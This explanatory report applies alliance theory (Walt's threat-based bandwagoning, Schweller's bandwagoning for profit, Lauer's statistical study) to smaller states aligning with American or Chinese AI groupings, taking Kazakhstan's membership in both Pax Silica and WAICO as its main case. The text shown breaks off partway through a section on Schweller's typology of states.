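# When smaller states bandwagon with an AI leader

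## What bandwagoning means and what an AI leader can offer or withhold

In international relations, bandwagoning means siding with a stronger or more threatening power instead of opposing it. Scholars first used the idea to explain military alliances, but it now also applies to artificial intelligence (AI), because American and Chinese firms control most of what other governments need to use advanced AI, and each of the two countries has founded a grouping for its partners. In late June 2026, Kazakhstan joined Pax Silica, the American-led grouping on AI, chips and critical minerals. On 16 July its representatives were in Shanghai to sign the agreement founding the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO), which China had proposed. In November Kazakhstan was still the only country known to have joined both (Alekeyev, 2026, *Kazakhstan Turns Its Dual AI Partnerships Into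 Regional Security Agenda*).

American officials have since made that position less comfortable. In August, Michael Martina of Reuters (2026) reported in *US to tell partners they must pick sides in AI race* that the State Department had drafted a letter warning dozens of governments that they would lose their place in the American coalition if they also joined Beijing's. The department had not sent the letter by early November. If it does, Kazakhstan could leave WAICO, leave Pax Silica, leave both, or try to stay in both for as long as Washington tolerates it. Scholars of alliances have a name for each of these courses, but the right name depends on why a government acts as well as on what it does.

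### Bandwagoning, balancing, neutrality and hedging

The American political scientist Kenneth Waltz brought the term "bandwagoning", meaning joining the stronger side, into theory in *Theory of International Politics* (1979). He compared it to party leadership contests. Once one candidate looks likely to win, the others usually join that side, because losing does not endanger them and the winner has posts to hand out. Waltz expected weaker states that are free to choose to tend to join the weaker coalition instead, because a dominant state can harm those around it. He called this balancing. In this usage, the difference between bandwagoning and balancing depends on which side is more powerful.

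Stephen Walt redefined bandwagoning in terms of threat rather than power, first in a 1985 article and then in his 1987 book *The Origins of Alliances*. A state bandwagons when it aligns with the source of the threat, and balances when it aligns with others against it. Threat depends on distance, offensive weapons and apparent intentions as well as power, so the strongest state is not necessarily the most threatening.

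Western Europe's alignment after 1945 is classified differently under the two usages. The United States was richer and stronger than the Soviet Union by almost any measure, so Britain and West Germany were bandwagoning in Waltz's sense when they sided with it. Walt classed the same decision as balancing, because the Soviet Union was closer and Western Europeans feared its army. The same problem arises with AI. American firms have the best models and design the best chips, so a government that joins an American AI grouping because it fears China is siding with the stronger power to oppose the more threatening one. Walt's usage is more helpful here because it distinguishes such a government from one that joins the United States because it fears the United States. Neither author said much about states that fear nobody and simply want a share of the gains, a motive that Randall Schweller later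 made central to the subject.

Neutral and hedging governments both decline to choose a side. A neutral government stays out of both camps and accepts that it may get little from either, while a hedging government cooperates with both rivals so that no single outcome is ruinous. A Belfer Center country report (2026) calls Kazakhstan a hedger and traces its "multivector" foreign policy, with ties to Russia, China, the United States and Europe, back to the first years of independence. *Kazakhstan's Role in Pax Silica After WAICO* (The Times of Central Asia, 2026) points out that joining two AI groupings fits that record. Kazakhstan also hedges in technology. Alekeyev notes that it launched its national language model, AlemLLM, with the Chinese company 01.AI, while its teachers use generative AI under licences from OpenAI.

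One can fairly object to using any of this vocabulary for AI agreements. Korolev (2024), in *The stadial model of alignment formation (SMAF)*, found more than 30 definitions of "alliance" in the literature and observed that Walt uses "alliance" and "alignment" interchangeably without giving indicators for either. In Korolev's own model, military cooperation is the backbone of alignment. By that standard, a declaration on supply chains shows very little alignment, and a government could sign one while its army trained with the other side.

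Korolev also argues that treaties can be misleading and that working cooperation is a better measure of alignment, which applies well to AI. In June 2025, a year before Kazakhstan signed anything with either AI leader's grouping, the German Marshall Fund's *Russia and China in Central Asia's Technology Stack* (2025) described Chinese digital projects as deepening Central Asia's strategic dependence on Beijing. An observer can learn more from equipment already installed than from a signature. Signing still matters as a public act that may have negative consequences for the signatory, but it is weak evidence of alignment when nothing else changes.

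### Three questions for sorting cases

The cases differ in who threatens the state, what it gives up by aligning, and whether it would still align if the threat or the reward disappeared.

A state bandwagons for safety when it sides with a power to avoid being harmed by that same power. An island state within reach of an AI leader's navy might do this after hackers working for the leader shut down its ports twice in a year. Its government would sign the leader's AI pact, install the leader's port software and send home the engineers a rival power had lent it. If the attacks became impossible, it would ask the engineers back.

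A mountain republic acts in almost the same way for a different reason. Its neighbour is massing drones on the border, while the AI leader is far away and has never threatened it. The republic joins the leader's pact, buys its surveillance software and removes the neighbour's telecommunications equipment. Both countries have joined the strongest AI power and shut out a rival, but the republic did so because it fears its neighbour. Its interest in the pact would fade if the neighbour withdrew its drones, whatever the leader did. In Walt's terms, the republic is balancing, because it is seeking protection against a third state.

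Suppose a trading port buys 10,000 AI chips from the leader's largest chipmaker at the market price. It faces no threat and signs no pact, and a month later it buys network equipment from the rival. The port is a customer and has not aligned with anyone, because it has given up only money. If the leader's government then offers the next shipment early and at a discount in exchange for removing the rival's equipment, and the port agrees, it is bandwagoning for profit. It has given up a relationship for a reward, and it would probably restore that relationship if the discount ended.

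The second question is the main way to distinguish alignment from trade, and governments leave fairly good evidence for answering it in the contracts they cancel, the suppliers they exclude and the export controls they adopt. The third is much harder to answer because it concerns what would have happened in different circumstances. The nearest substitute is to look for moments when a threat or a reward changed and see whether the government changed its position. Official explanations are of limited help, since a government that is appeasing a bully has every reason to call the arrangement a partnership, and one that wants discounted chips may prefer to talk about security. A state can also want both chips and air defence from the same supplier, and then the test can at most show which of the two it would be less willing to lose.

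### What an AI leader controls

An AI leader is a state whose firms hold the best models, or the chips and computing needed to build them. It can offer a smaller partner several layers of benefits. The leader can take back more of some layers than others, and this difference matters a great deal to the partner.

| Layer | What the partner gets | What the leader can withdraw later |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | Processors for training and running models | Future shipments, support and replacements; delivered chips keep working |
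| Data centres and cloud computing | Computing capacity, at home or abroad | The service, where a foreign firm runs it; the building and power supply stay |
| Closed models | Use of a model that stays on its maker's servers | All of it, at short notice |
| Investment | Money for plants, data centres and mines | Whatever the investor has not yet spent |
| Security help | Cyber defence, intelligence, arms, training | Most of it, though skills and delivered equipment remain |
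| Open-weight models | A copy of the model itself | New versions and support; the copy stays |

AI processors need replacing every few years, according to an analysis summarised in bne IntelliNews' *Washington may force Kazakhstan to choose between competing US, China AI alliances*. Buyers must therefore keep buying through supply channels that the United States and its partners control, and American export controls can close those channels. The analysis cites as a precedent the Emirati AI company G42, which removed equipment made by China's Huawei as it moved closer to the United States.

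Closed models give a leader its quickest way to apply pressure. The customer sends questions to a server and receives answers, but never has a copy of the model. If the maker ends the service, by choice or on its government's orders, the customer keeps the software it built around the model but no longer has the model that software needs.

The maker of an open-weight model publishes its parameters, the numbers that training produces, so anyone with suitable computers can download and run the model without the maker's continuing consent. A ministry that has stored a copy of Qwen, the model family of China's Alibaba, can keep using it after a quarrel with Beijing, although it still needs chips and the copy will become outdated if no new versions follow. An open model therefore reduces a partner's dependence on the model's maker but leaves its dependence on the chip supplier about the same.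 It also gives the leader less to bargain with, since a threat to withdraw what the partner already holds has little force. Some in Central Asia see this as a real difference between the American and Chinese offers. One expert quoted by The Times of Central Asia said that the Americans were moving away from open source while China's initiative envisaged it "without restrictions". That is one person's reading, and it describes an intention more than a guarantee.

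The US government also sells the layers together. Under its AI exports programme, groups of companies offer foreign buyers a package of hardware and infrastructure, data pipelines, models, cybersecurity measures and applications. According to GPPi's *What the American AI Exports Program Means for Europe* (2026), in principle at least 51 percent of the hardware's value must be American-made, and the models must come from companies under majority American ownership and control. Chinese and Chinese-controlled firms may not take part, and the package may not include Chinese open-weight models such as DeepSeek, Qwen or Moonshot AI's Kimi.

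These conditions bind the consortium that assembles the package, according to GPPi, a policy institute in Berlin. They do not forbid the buyer to run a Chinese model on other machines. But a government that builds its public services on such a package gives up much of that freedom in practice, without any treaty recording it, because changing one layer later means working around the rest.

Withdrawal also makes it harder to distinguish bandwagoning out of fear from bandwagoning for profit. A government that has never had American chips misses a gain if it is refused them. A government whose hospitals and tax office already run on an American cloud would be directly harmed if the service stopped. The leader withholds technology in both cases, but the second government has something to fear that it did not have before it accepted the offer. A workable rule is to measure harm from the state's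 current position. By that rule, a state can join a leader for profit and stay with it for safety, even if the leader's conduct doesn't change.

### Pax Silica and WAICO

The United States and a first group of partners launched Pax Silica on 12 December 2025 by signing a short declaration in Washington. The State Department runs the initiative under Jacob Helberg, its under secretary for economic affairs. The declaration, reprinted in full in NE Global's *U.S. launches "Pax Silica" initiative to unleash AI potential*, is non-binding and uses soft verbs such as "encourage", "seek" and "intend". Signatories intend to cooperate on investment security and to act, "as appropriate", against unfair trade practices in third countries. They recognise the importance of coordinating how they enforce their protections for sensitive technology. In the most demanding line, they seek to "build and deploy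 only trusted information networks", including data centres, free from the control of countries of concern. The text does not name China or bar signatories from joining other organisations.

In return, signatories will "endeavor to provide access to trusted partners to the full stack" of AI technology. The promise contains no quantities, dates or money, but it is a change of direction. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have sorted countries into tiers and capped chip sales to most of them. The Trump administration rescinded it that May. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) calls the new offer a volte-face and noted in March that it came with no licensing requirements yet. A government that signs joins a list of partners the United States has said it would like to supply, but does not obtain a licence for any particular chip.

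Some of the rewards are still proposals. Two US senators have drafted a bill to create a State Department office with a $500 million fund to subsidise allied governments' purchases of American technology, according to Reuters' *US lawmakers seek to undercut Chinese AI and tech sales abroad*. Partners expect broader benefits. The Government of Kazakhstan's *Kazakhstan Joins the Pax Silica Initiative to Develop AI Infrastructure* mentions investment, technology partnerships, high-tech manufacturing and a stronger place in global supply chains. These expectations are consistent with a state hoping for profit, but for the reasons above they do not establish its motive.

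WAICO has the firmer legal form. China Daily's *China proposes global cooperation body on AI* (2025) reported that China's premier, Li Qiang, proposed it at a conference in Shanghai on 26 July 2025. A year later, 29 countries signed its founding agreement, which creates an independent intergovernmental organisation with its seat in Shanghai and membership open to any state. A Council takes the decisions and a Secretariat carries them out, according to *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation* by SESEC, a European standardisation project in China. WAICO's three priorities are building AI skills and capacity in developing countries, matching suppliers of AI with countries that need it, and supporting the United Nations' work on AI governance.

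Members' obligations are much less clear. Kazakhstan's published summary of the agreement covers civilian cooperation, narrowing technological gaps, and common approaches to governance, standards and safety. The Times of Central Asia found that it did not mention data sharing, access to computing, procurement or controlled technology. China's president, Xi Jinping, made more concrete offers. IANS's *Pax Silica and WAICO may herald new era of bloc politics* (2026) lists 5,000 AI training places, centres for applying AI with bodies such as the African Union and the Association of Southeast Asian Nations, and a weather-forecasting system for 30 countries. Xi offered the training places to developing countries in general. If a country can have them without joining, they do little to explain why it joined.

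China also attaches a principle to the organisation, "digital sovereignty", which holds that every country may choose its own path of technological development. Stanciuc (2026), in *China's AI alliance keeps growing, just as Washington tells countries to choose*, traces it to a position paper that Beijing released in July for a United Nations meeting. The principle appeals to governments that dislike American conditions, and China gives up little by stating it. But SESEC raises the possibility that members with limited technology of their own will adopt Chinese-led standards by default.

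On paper, then, the treaty body requires less exclusivity than the non-binding declaration may soon imply, because the State Department's draft letter went beyond the declaration's text. The letter, which Outlook Business' *China or US* quoted, called a signature "not merely a membership subscription, but a commitment". This kind of exclusivity demand, which requires a partner to stay out of the rival's arrangements, would change the answer to the second sorting question. Kazakhstan gave up nothing visible when it joined Pax Silica, but if it now had to leave WAICO to stay, its membership would start to look like alignment. The penalty in the draft is exclusion from the coalition, and how much that would hurt depends on whether American officials then also restrict chips, which the declaration leaves open.

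### Which states count as smaller

A "smaller" state here is one that cannot supply itself with advanced chips, leading models and the computing to run them, and so must get them from a leader or go without, regardless of its population or wealth. Indonesia, with more than 280 million people, and Laos, with fewer than 8 million, are both smaller states in this sense, and both were founding members of WAICO. The term also covers the United Arab Emirates (UAE), a signatory of Pax Silica and one of the richest countries in the world per head.

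These states differ in what they can offer in return, and Laos has far less to bargain with than Kazakhstan. Kazakhstan mined about 40 percent of the world's uranium in 2025 and supplied 28 percent of the uranium delivered to American civilian reactor operators that year, The Times of Central Asia reports, which gives it some protection. The analysis in bne IntelliNews argues that punishing Kazakhstan over WAICO could damage the mineral supply that made the United States want it in Pax Silica. Helberg has also suggested that minerals are less sensitive than semiconductor manufacturing, which leaves room for a partner that mostly mines and refines them.

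The UAE has money, cheap energy and its own AI industry, so it can order computing on a scale that few governments can match. But it relies on others to design and manufacture the chips, and the US government decides whether they may ship. Alekeyev calls this structural power, the political economist Susan Strange's term for the capacity to set the framework within which others act, so that states still choose, but from options that others have defined.

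Emirati officials describe their position similarly. Omran Sharaf, the assistant foreign minister for advanced science and technology, said the country's goal was "strategic autonomy through international collaboration with trusted partners" in Axios' *China's AI progress strains U.S. alliance pitch* (2026). A week later, in Axios' *Trump puts allies on notice* (2026), Sharaf asked that such partners help design technology controls, "rather than having something that gets imposed".

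## Joining the stronger side for safety

A government that sides with an AI leader out of fear of it would be making an unusual choice, according to Walt. In the opening chapter of *The Origins of Alliances*, he argued that states balance against a threatening power far more often than they bandwagon with it, and that neither foreign aid nor the work of foreign agents and advisers is a powerful cause of alignment by itself. During the Cold War, officials in Washington mostly assumed that states tend to bandwagon. They expected allies to drift towards Moscow at any sign of American weakness, and they used that fear to justify staying in Vietnam. If Walt was right, smaller states bullied by an AI leader are likely to turn to one another or to its rival.

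He did allow for exceptions, and small states that depend on foreign technology meet some of his conditions for one.

### Why states usually balance

Walt's case for balancing rests on the difficulty of trusting a stronger partner. He argued in *Alliance Formation and the Balance of World Power* (1985) that a state risks its own survival if it fails to curb a potential hegemon, a state that could come to dominate all the others, before that state grows too strong. Joining the hegemon means relying on its "continued benevolence". Joining states that cannot easily dominate their allies is safer, and it gives a newcomer more influence because the weaker side needs it more. Waltz had limited this reasoning to cases where the weaker coalition is strong enough to discourage an attack, a condition Walt quoted in *Testing theories of alliance formation* (1988).

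McCallion (2024), in *Grand strategy*, an explainer for the American think tank Defense Priorities, describes how a weaker state's trust in a stronger one can fail. The weaker state follows the stronger one's foreign policy and expects it to stay out of domestic affairs in return. The stronger state may later dictate domestic policy too, install a government it prefers or annex the country, and by then the weaker state has no independent means of resisting. McCallion therefore ranks bandwagoning last, behind balancing and behind leaving other states to do the balancing. He cites Canada and Mexico as milder cases, since both have long accepted that the United States would not let them ally with a rival great power.

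A rising power's government may sincerely intend no harm, but it can change its mind or lose office to a more aggressive successor, and no promise it makes today rules out either. Political scientists call this a commitment problem. Savic and Shirkey (2017), in *Uncertainty, Threat, and International Security*, concluded from formal models that all balancing comes from this problem. If rising powers could bind themselves, their neighbours would make a deal with them instead of paying to arm. The same problem ought to discourage bandwagoning for safety, since the weaker state relies on a promise that the stronger one can easily break.

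Walt's emphasis on threat also explains why some coalitions grow far larger than a balance of power requires. In the Second World War, the defence spending of the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union exceeded Germany's by roughly 4.5 to 1. If only resources mattered, some of Germany's opponents should have switched sides to balance power. Walt argued that Germany's aggression made it more dangerous than its resources implied. By this logic, the size of an AI leader's lead matters less to its partners than whether they expect it to use that lead against them.

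### When giving in looks safer

Walt expected more bandwagoning when a state is much weaker than the power threatening it, when no allies are available, and when a war is already under way. He also gave weight to how near the threatening power is, how well it can attack, and whether concessions seem likely to satisfy it.

Weakness gives a small state a reason to accommodate a stronger power, because it can do little for an opposing coalition and may still lose heavily by joining one. Suppose a coalition facing a stronger power has a 50 percent chance of defeat, and a small state would lose 100 units of wealth and independence if that happened. By joining, the small state cuts the chance of defeat to 49 percent, which saves it one unit on average. But the stronger power would punish it for joining, with an expected loss of five units. Joining would leave the state four units worse off on average,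 so it does better to accommodate the stronger power.

A state should join the coalition only if the fall in the chance of defeat, multiplied by what the state has at stake, is greater than the expected harm from reprisals. A middle-sized state that could cut the chance of defeat to 40 percent would gain ten units and lose the same five to reprisals, so it should balance. Ten small states acting together could produce the same fall, and each would then come out five units ahead. But none has a reason to move first, because it would face the reprisals alone if the others did not join. Small states can therefore accommodate a power that they could have resisted together.

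The calculation explains why the state would not join the coalition, but not why it would join the stronger power, since it could also stay neutral. To give it a reason to join, the stronger power must punish neutrality too. Suppose neutral states face an expected loss of three units from this punishment, while the stronger power asks its followers for concessions worth two.

| Choice (invented figures) | Expected loss from the coalition's defeat | Other expected costs | Total |
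|---|---|---|---|
| Join the coalition | 49 | 5 (reprisals) | 54 |
| Stay out | 50 | 3 (pressure on neutrals) | 53 |
| Side with the stronger power | 50 | 2 (concessions) | 52 |

Bandwagoning is now the state's better choice, but only narrowly. If it lost more than three units through concessions, it would have done better to stay neutral. That loss is also the hardest number for the state to estimate in advance, because the stronger power may demand more once the state has no other allies.

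Walt's other conditions change one or more of these figures. A capable ally lowers the expected reprisals if it can arrive in time. Between the world wars, King Leopold of Belgium defended his country's neutrality by arguing that even prompt help would come only after an invader had struck. Urho Kekkonen, later president of Finland, made a similar case for reconciliation with Moscow. He said that a country on Russia's border that allied with another great power would be the first to fall and would have no say over war and peace.

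A power that is close and well equipped to attack is more dangerous to resist, because it can do its damage before anyone responds. Concessions make sense only if they are likely to satisfy the power that demands them, so neighbours have little reason to concede anything to a state that seems set on conquest regardless. While the outcome of a war is uncertain, a small state's help may still matter, but once one side is clearly winning, the safest course is to be on good terms with the winner. Romania and Bulgaria both left Germany's side in 1944 as the Soviet army reached them.

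### How often weak states give in

Walt drew his main evidence from the alliances that Middle Eastern states formed with each other and with the superpowers between 1955 and 1979. He used diplomatic history to judge what each government was responding to. This method can detect fear, which a list of treaties cannot, but the results depend on the researcher's judgement. Schweller (1994), in *Bandwagoning for Profit*, disagreed with Walt on much but considered his survey of alliances in the regions he studied the most thorough available. However, the setting probably favoured balancing. Because Washington and Moscow were competing for clients, a Middle Eastern government that felt threatened could usually find a strong ally, so a lack of available allies, one of Walt's main conditions for bandwagoning, was rare.

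In 1988 Walt applied the theory to Iran, Turkey, India and Pakistan and again concluded that threats explained their alliances better than power did. Iran in 1946 should have been likely to bandwagon. It was weak, it bordered the Soviet Union, and Soviet troops had stayed in the north after the British and Americans left. Its prime minister, Ahmad Qavam, spent months trying to placate Moscow. He agreed to an oil concession and in August gave three members of the communist Tudeh party cabinet posts. In October he dismissed them, and then moved to retake the province of Azerbaijan from a rebel government.

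American support at that point was mostly advice to rely on the United Nations. Washington announced a sale of several million dollars' worth of military equipment only after Qavam had dismissed the Tudeh ministers. Iran thus balanced without a firm ally, at least once conciliation had failed. Even the oil concession gave away less than it seemed to, because it needed approval from a parliament that, Qavam argued, Iran could not elect until Soviet troops had gone. The parliament that eventually met rejected it. Iran would have looked like a bandwagoner in August 1946 but like a balancer by November.

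Turkey's late move towards the Allies in the Second World War is hard to classify for another reason. Walt read it as an attempt to get British or American support against the Soviet Union, although it looked like a rush to join the winners. On that reading, Turkey was seeking protection against a third state. Walt also loosened his two categories in the 1988 article. Glenn Snyder (1991) pointed out in *Alliances, balance, and stability* that Walt now treated balancing and bandwagoning as ideal types, and advised states to align with one side "while maintaining cordial relations with the other". Much of what this report calls hedging would fit that description.

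Snyder thought the 1930s did not bear out the claim that balancing predominates, though he granted that the decade was hardly typical. Several Eastern European governments aligned with Germany in those years, and the Soviet Union signed a pact with it in 1939. Savic and Shirkey say the small states of East Central Europe mixed bandwagoning with hiding, with disastrous results. By hiding, they mean recognising a threat and deliberately doing nothing about it.

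The historian Paul Schroeder made hiding central to his criticism of neo-realism in *Historical Reality vs. Neo-Realist Theory* (1994). *Aliančné správanie štátov v teórii rovnováhy moci* (Lauer, 2017), a Slovak-language study of alliances, summarises his argument. Schroeder thought that states hide from threats more often than they balance against them. They hide by ignoring a threat, declaring neutrality or seeking guarantees from several sides. They also sometimes try to "transcend" a conflict by agreeing on rules and institutions that would stop it recurring. He thought bandwagoning was also more common than balancing, especially among smaller states.

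Eric Labs asked the question directly in *Do Weak States Bandwagon?* (1992). Lauer lists him and Robert Keohane among the scholars who dispute that weak states bandwagon more often than the theory had supposed. Lauer observes that both camps had argued mainly from theory and a few closely studied cases, so each could easily find supporting examples.

Walt and his defenders have good answers to part of this criticism. Walt replied that German intentions were ambiguous before the Munich agreement of 1938, and that the democracies that had been slow to oppose Hitler responded vigorously after March 1939. According to Schweller, Walt's theory already predicts most of the bandwagoning that his critics found, because the governments concerned were weak. But if the theory predicts that weak states bandwagon, we can infer little about Laos or Kazakhstan from the finding that states generally balance.

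Lauer contributed a count of how often states bandwagoned or balanced. He examined 37 states, 27 in Europe and 10 in South America, between 1816 and 1939, and treated each year of a state's existence as one observation, for a total of about 2,600. For each observation, he identified the state's main threat by adding a score for power to a score for closeness. The power score was based on population, urbanisation, iron and steel output, energy use, military spending and troop numbers, and the closeness score on shared land borders and the distance between capitals. He counted an alliance with the main threat as bandwagoning and an alliance with anyone else as balancing. If a state had both, he classified it by the stronger commitment, or as neither if the commitments were equal.

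He found 896 state-years of balancing and only 68 of bandwagoning, a ratio of about 13 to 1. In nearly two-thirds of all observations, states did neither. The ratio overstates balancing because it counts any treaty with a state other than the main threat, even if the treaty was unrelated to that threat. The method also misses governments that give in without signing an alliance, and it leaves out intentions, which are a large part of what Walt meant by threat. Still, these flaws would have to be very large to reverse the ratio.

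Lauer then used regression analysis to see what made each kind of behaviour more likely. This statistical method estimates the effect of each factor while holding the others constant.

| Factor | Balancing, Europe | Balancing, South America | Bandwagoning, Europe | Bandwagoning, South America |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| State is stronger | More | No clear effect | No clear effect | Less |
| Main threat is closer | More | Less | No clear effect | More, on weak evidence |
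| More potential allies | More | Less | No clear effect | No clear effect |
| State is more democratic | Less | Less | No clear effect | More, on weak evidence |

The evidence for Walt's conditions is mixed. South American states behaved as he expected when the threat was near, but European states did the opposite. Having potential allies encouraged balancing in Europe and discouraged it in South America, perhaps, as Lauer suggests, because each South American state left the balancing to the others. Lauer concluded that weaker states tend to join the threatening state and that Labs's argument does not hold in general. The South American figures support him, but the European figures support him only in part. Weak European states balanced less than strong ones without clearly bandwagoning more, which looks a lot like the hiding that Schroeder described.

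More recently, Carter (2022), in *Revisiting the Bandwagoning Hypothesis*, looked only at weak states facing aggressive neighbours. Such states do form alliances with regional aggressors when they face an external threat, especially when they are also in political trouble at home. This is the best statistical support for the idea that weak states bandwagon under pressure. But a state that allies with an aggressor is bandwagoning for safety only if the aggressor itself poses the external threat. If the threat comes from someone else, the state is seeking the aggressor's protection against a third party. Carter's finding about domestic trouble also raises the possibility that the threat that matters most to the government is a domestic one.

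### Rulers with enemies at home

Walt and Waltz both wrote as though leaders want above all to keep their state safe. Steven David argued in 1991 that many leaders in what was then called the Third World worry more about staying in power, since a coup or a rebellion can kill them as surely as an invasion can. He called their behaviour omnibalancing. Such leaders weigh every domestic and foreign threat to their rule, and appease the lesser enemies so that they can concentrate on the worst one. In David's account, quoted by Schweller, a ruler may side with a superpower that is threatening him because it backs his most dangerous opponents and could call them off.

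David's examples came from the 1970s, when Egypt turned to the United States and Ethiopia turned to the Soviet Union. Each moved towards a power that had supported its enemies. He declined to call either case bandwagoning, because neither government had appeased its main threat. Deborah Larson, another critic of Walt, argued more broadly that siding with a great power can help a fragile government by ending foreign subversion, weakening domestic rivals, bringing in economic help and lending the regime "an aura of invincibility".

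Walt could accept most of this. A ruler who appeases a lesser enemy in order to resist a greater one is balancing against the greatest danger, as his theory says. But if the greatest danger can be any person or group, inside the country or out, almost any alignment can be described after the fact as balancing, and the theory predicts less. David's version is easier to test because it implies that alignment depends on who is in power. If a new ruler with different enemies takes over and the country changes sides while its neighbours stay the same, omnibalancing is the better explanation.

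An AI leader could help a nervous ruler stay in power. Its firms could supply systems that recognise faces in a crowd, sort through intercepted messages or identify the organisers of a protest, along with the engineers to run them. Its security services could protect the ruler's own networks and pass on what they learn about plots. The leader could also stop working against the ruler, for instance by ending an online campaign on behalf of the opposition. A ruler who feared a coup more than an invasion might sign the leader's AI pact or exclude a rival's equipment in return.

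Many governments buy surveillance technology from abroad without aligning with the seller. A ruler's wish to stay in power could plausibly explain why some country joins an AI leader's camp in the future, but so far this is conjecture. This motive would also be hard to detect, since the country itself might gain no safety or income from joining.

### Which conditions an AI lead could create

Of these conditions, dependence on services that a leader can withdraw has the closest precedent. In March 2025, after a public quarrel between the two presidents, the United States stopped sharing intelligence with Ukraine and suspended its access to some commercial satellite images. It restored both about a week later, when Ukraine accepted an American proposal for a 30-day ceasefire. Ukraine was already aligned with the United States because of Russia, and it changed a policy rather than its allegiance.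 But it had reason to fear harm from its own protector that week, and it ended the harm by making a concession.

Closed AI models and foreign-run cloud services would give an AI leader the same kind of hold over governments that come to rely on them. It is conjecture whether a threat to cut off access would make a government comply or look for another supplier. The response probably depends on how quickly the government could replace what it lost. A government could absorb the loss if it had a substitute ready, but without one it would be unable to wait for help, as King Leopold's Belgium was.

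The American pressure on record so far is milder than this. The State Department's draft letter threatens only exclusion from Pax Silica. If a government that has received little through the grouping gave in to avoid exclusion, that would be closer to bandwagoning for profit.

Coercion by cyberattack also has precedents. In one of the best known, attackers spent weeks in 2007 flooding the websites of Estonia's government, banks and newspapers with traffic during a dispute over the relocation of a Soviet war memorial. Estonian officials blamed Russia, but Estonia did not move towards Moscow. Walt would have predicted this, because Estonia had strong allies in NATO. A leader with much better AI might be able to disable more targets at once and repeat the attack after every repair. That could work against a state without allies, though this is an inference from Walt's conditions rather than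 from an actual case.

Jack Levy and William Thompson, whose research Lauer summarises, found that land powers do not balance against leading naval powers in the usual way, because a state with a strong fleet and a small army rarely threatens anyone's territory. The United States has long looked like that kind of power to most of the world, which helps explain why so many states have accepted its lead. AI could make distance less protective if it let a leader do serious damage from far away without sending an army. Other states might then fear a distant leader more, but that fear could as easily lead them to balance against it as to submit.

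Savic and Shirkey found in their models that uncertainty about what a rising power can do troubles potential balancers more than uncertainty about what it wants. A small government can count a neighbour's tanks, but it may have little idea what an AI leader's cyber tools could do until someone uses them. It might overestimate them and give in too early, or underestimate them and resist when it shouldn't.

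Concessions are worth making only to a leader that will keep its word, and recent American policy gives partners some reason for doubt. The AI Diffusion Rule lasted only about four months. Its repeal helped many of the countries it would have restricted, but it also showed how quickly the terms can change, even when partners have done nothing to prompt it. A government that gives up a Chinese supplier to satisfy one American administration has no assurance that the next will keep the same terms. China has the same problem with partners that worry about how it will use its power later, including those with claims in the South China Sea.

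Of the conditions for bandwagoning, AI leaders have the most obvious interest in creating the belief that the contest is already over. Walt expected states to join the likely winner near the end of a war, and a leader that could persuade others that its AI lead was permanent might get the same result without fighting. But Romania and Bulgaria could see Soviet troops arriving, and a small government has no such evidence that an AI race is over. It can also wait as long as American and Chinese suppliers both want its business.

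## Joining for profit and access

A government courted by both American and Chinese suppliers may side with one country without fearing either. Schweller's 1994 article is about choices of this kind, which Walt did not design his theory to explain. Schweller argued that states usually join a stronger power in the hope of gaining something, and that other scholars had missed this because they looked only at states in danger.

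### Schweller's case against Walt

According to Schweller, every state in the two regions Walt studied had faced a serious threat throughout the period. Such cases can show a government resisting a threat or giving in to it, but not an unthreatened government joining a strong power for a reward. Schweller concluded that Walt had explained how states respond to danger, which is only part of why they form alliances. He also objected that Walt's definition of bandwagoning described surrender, whereas in ordinary English people can climb on a bandwagon simply because they expect it to win. Walt had himself listed a share of the spoils as a motive in 1985, with Mussolini's attack on France as an example, but his theory did not allow for it.

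Waltz had written that states care first about keeping their position. Schweller accepted this only for satisfied states. A dissatisfied state wants something it does not have, such as a lost province, and will not get it by preventing others from gaining. Balancing protects what a state already has, but it always requires spending on arms or accepting a risk of war. Bandwagoning for gain usually requires little sacrifice, so he believed it was more common than Walt had found.

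If states want different things, their choice of partner should depend on whose aims fit their own. In 1940 the British ambassador, Stafford Cripps, proposed to Stalin that their two countries restore the European balance of power against Germany. Stalin replied that the old balance had oppressed the Soviet Union as well as Germany, and that he would try to prevent its return. By Waltz's logic he should have joined the weaker side, but he preferred the side that was breaking up an order he disliked. The episode is evidence of Stalin's aims, but weak evidence that his choice served him, because Germany invaded the Soviet Union a year later.

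A strong power can attract partners without threatening them. Schweller thought rewards worked better than force, because a state forced to join will leave as soon as it can. Napoleon enlarged Bavaria, Baden and Württemberg at the expense of smaller German states, and all three joined him willingly. Later he attacked his own allies, and Schweller thought the coalition that defeated him would never have formed without those attacks. Some other examples are less clear. Tsar Alexander I allied with Napoleon in 1807 in return for promised territory, but Napoleon had just beaten the Russian army at Friedland, so fear could explain the alliance just as well as greed.

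### Lions, lambs, jackals and wolves

Schweller sorted states by how much they would sacrifice to gain what they want (*x*) and how much they would sacrifice to defend what they have (*y*). He defined a state's interest as *x* − *y*. This is negative for satisfied states and positive for dissatisfied ones, which he called revisionist.

| Kind of state | Would pay to defend what it has | Would pay to gain more | Usual behaviour |
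|---|---|---|---|
| Lion | A lot | A little | Balances, or leaves the balancing to others |
| Lamb | A little | A little | Appeases threats, follows the trend or keeps its distance |
| Jackal | A lot | Even more | Joins a leader to share its gains, while avoiding large risks |
| Wolf | Little by comparison | Almost anything | Leads the expansion itself |

His lions are satisfied great powers. He counted Czechoslovakia and Austria in the 1930s as lambs, Mussolini's Italy as a jackal and Hitler's Germany as a wolf. His score subtracts what a state would sacrifice to defend itself from what it would sacrifice to gain more, but the difference alone isn't enough to classify a state. A state that would sacrifice 2 to defend itself and 1 to gain more scores −1, and so does a state that would sacrifice 10 and 9, but only the first is a lamb.

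He also described several forms of bandwagoning. In jackal bandwagoning, a lesser power attaches itself to an expanding one to share in the spoils. Hungary gained parts of Czechoslovakia this way in 1938 and 1939, and it joined Germany's Anti-Comintern Pact and left the League of Nations. Piling on happens at the end of a war, when the winner is clear. Stalin wanted to fight Japan in 1945 so he could share in occupying it. Other states join what they take to be the wave of the future. After Germany's victories in May 1940, Japan gave up its neutral policy and moved towards the Axis, and a catchphrase of the day was "Don't miss the bus". Contagion is a chain reaction among neighbours, such as the approaches that Jordan, Syria and Lebanon reportedly made to Israel after its 1993 accord with the Palestine Liberation Organization.

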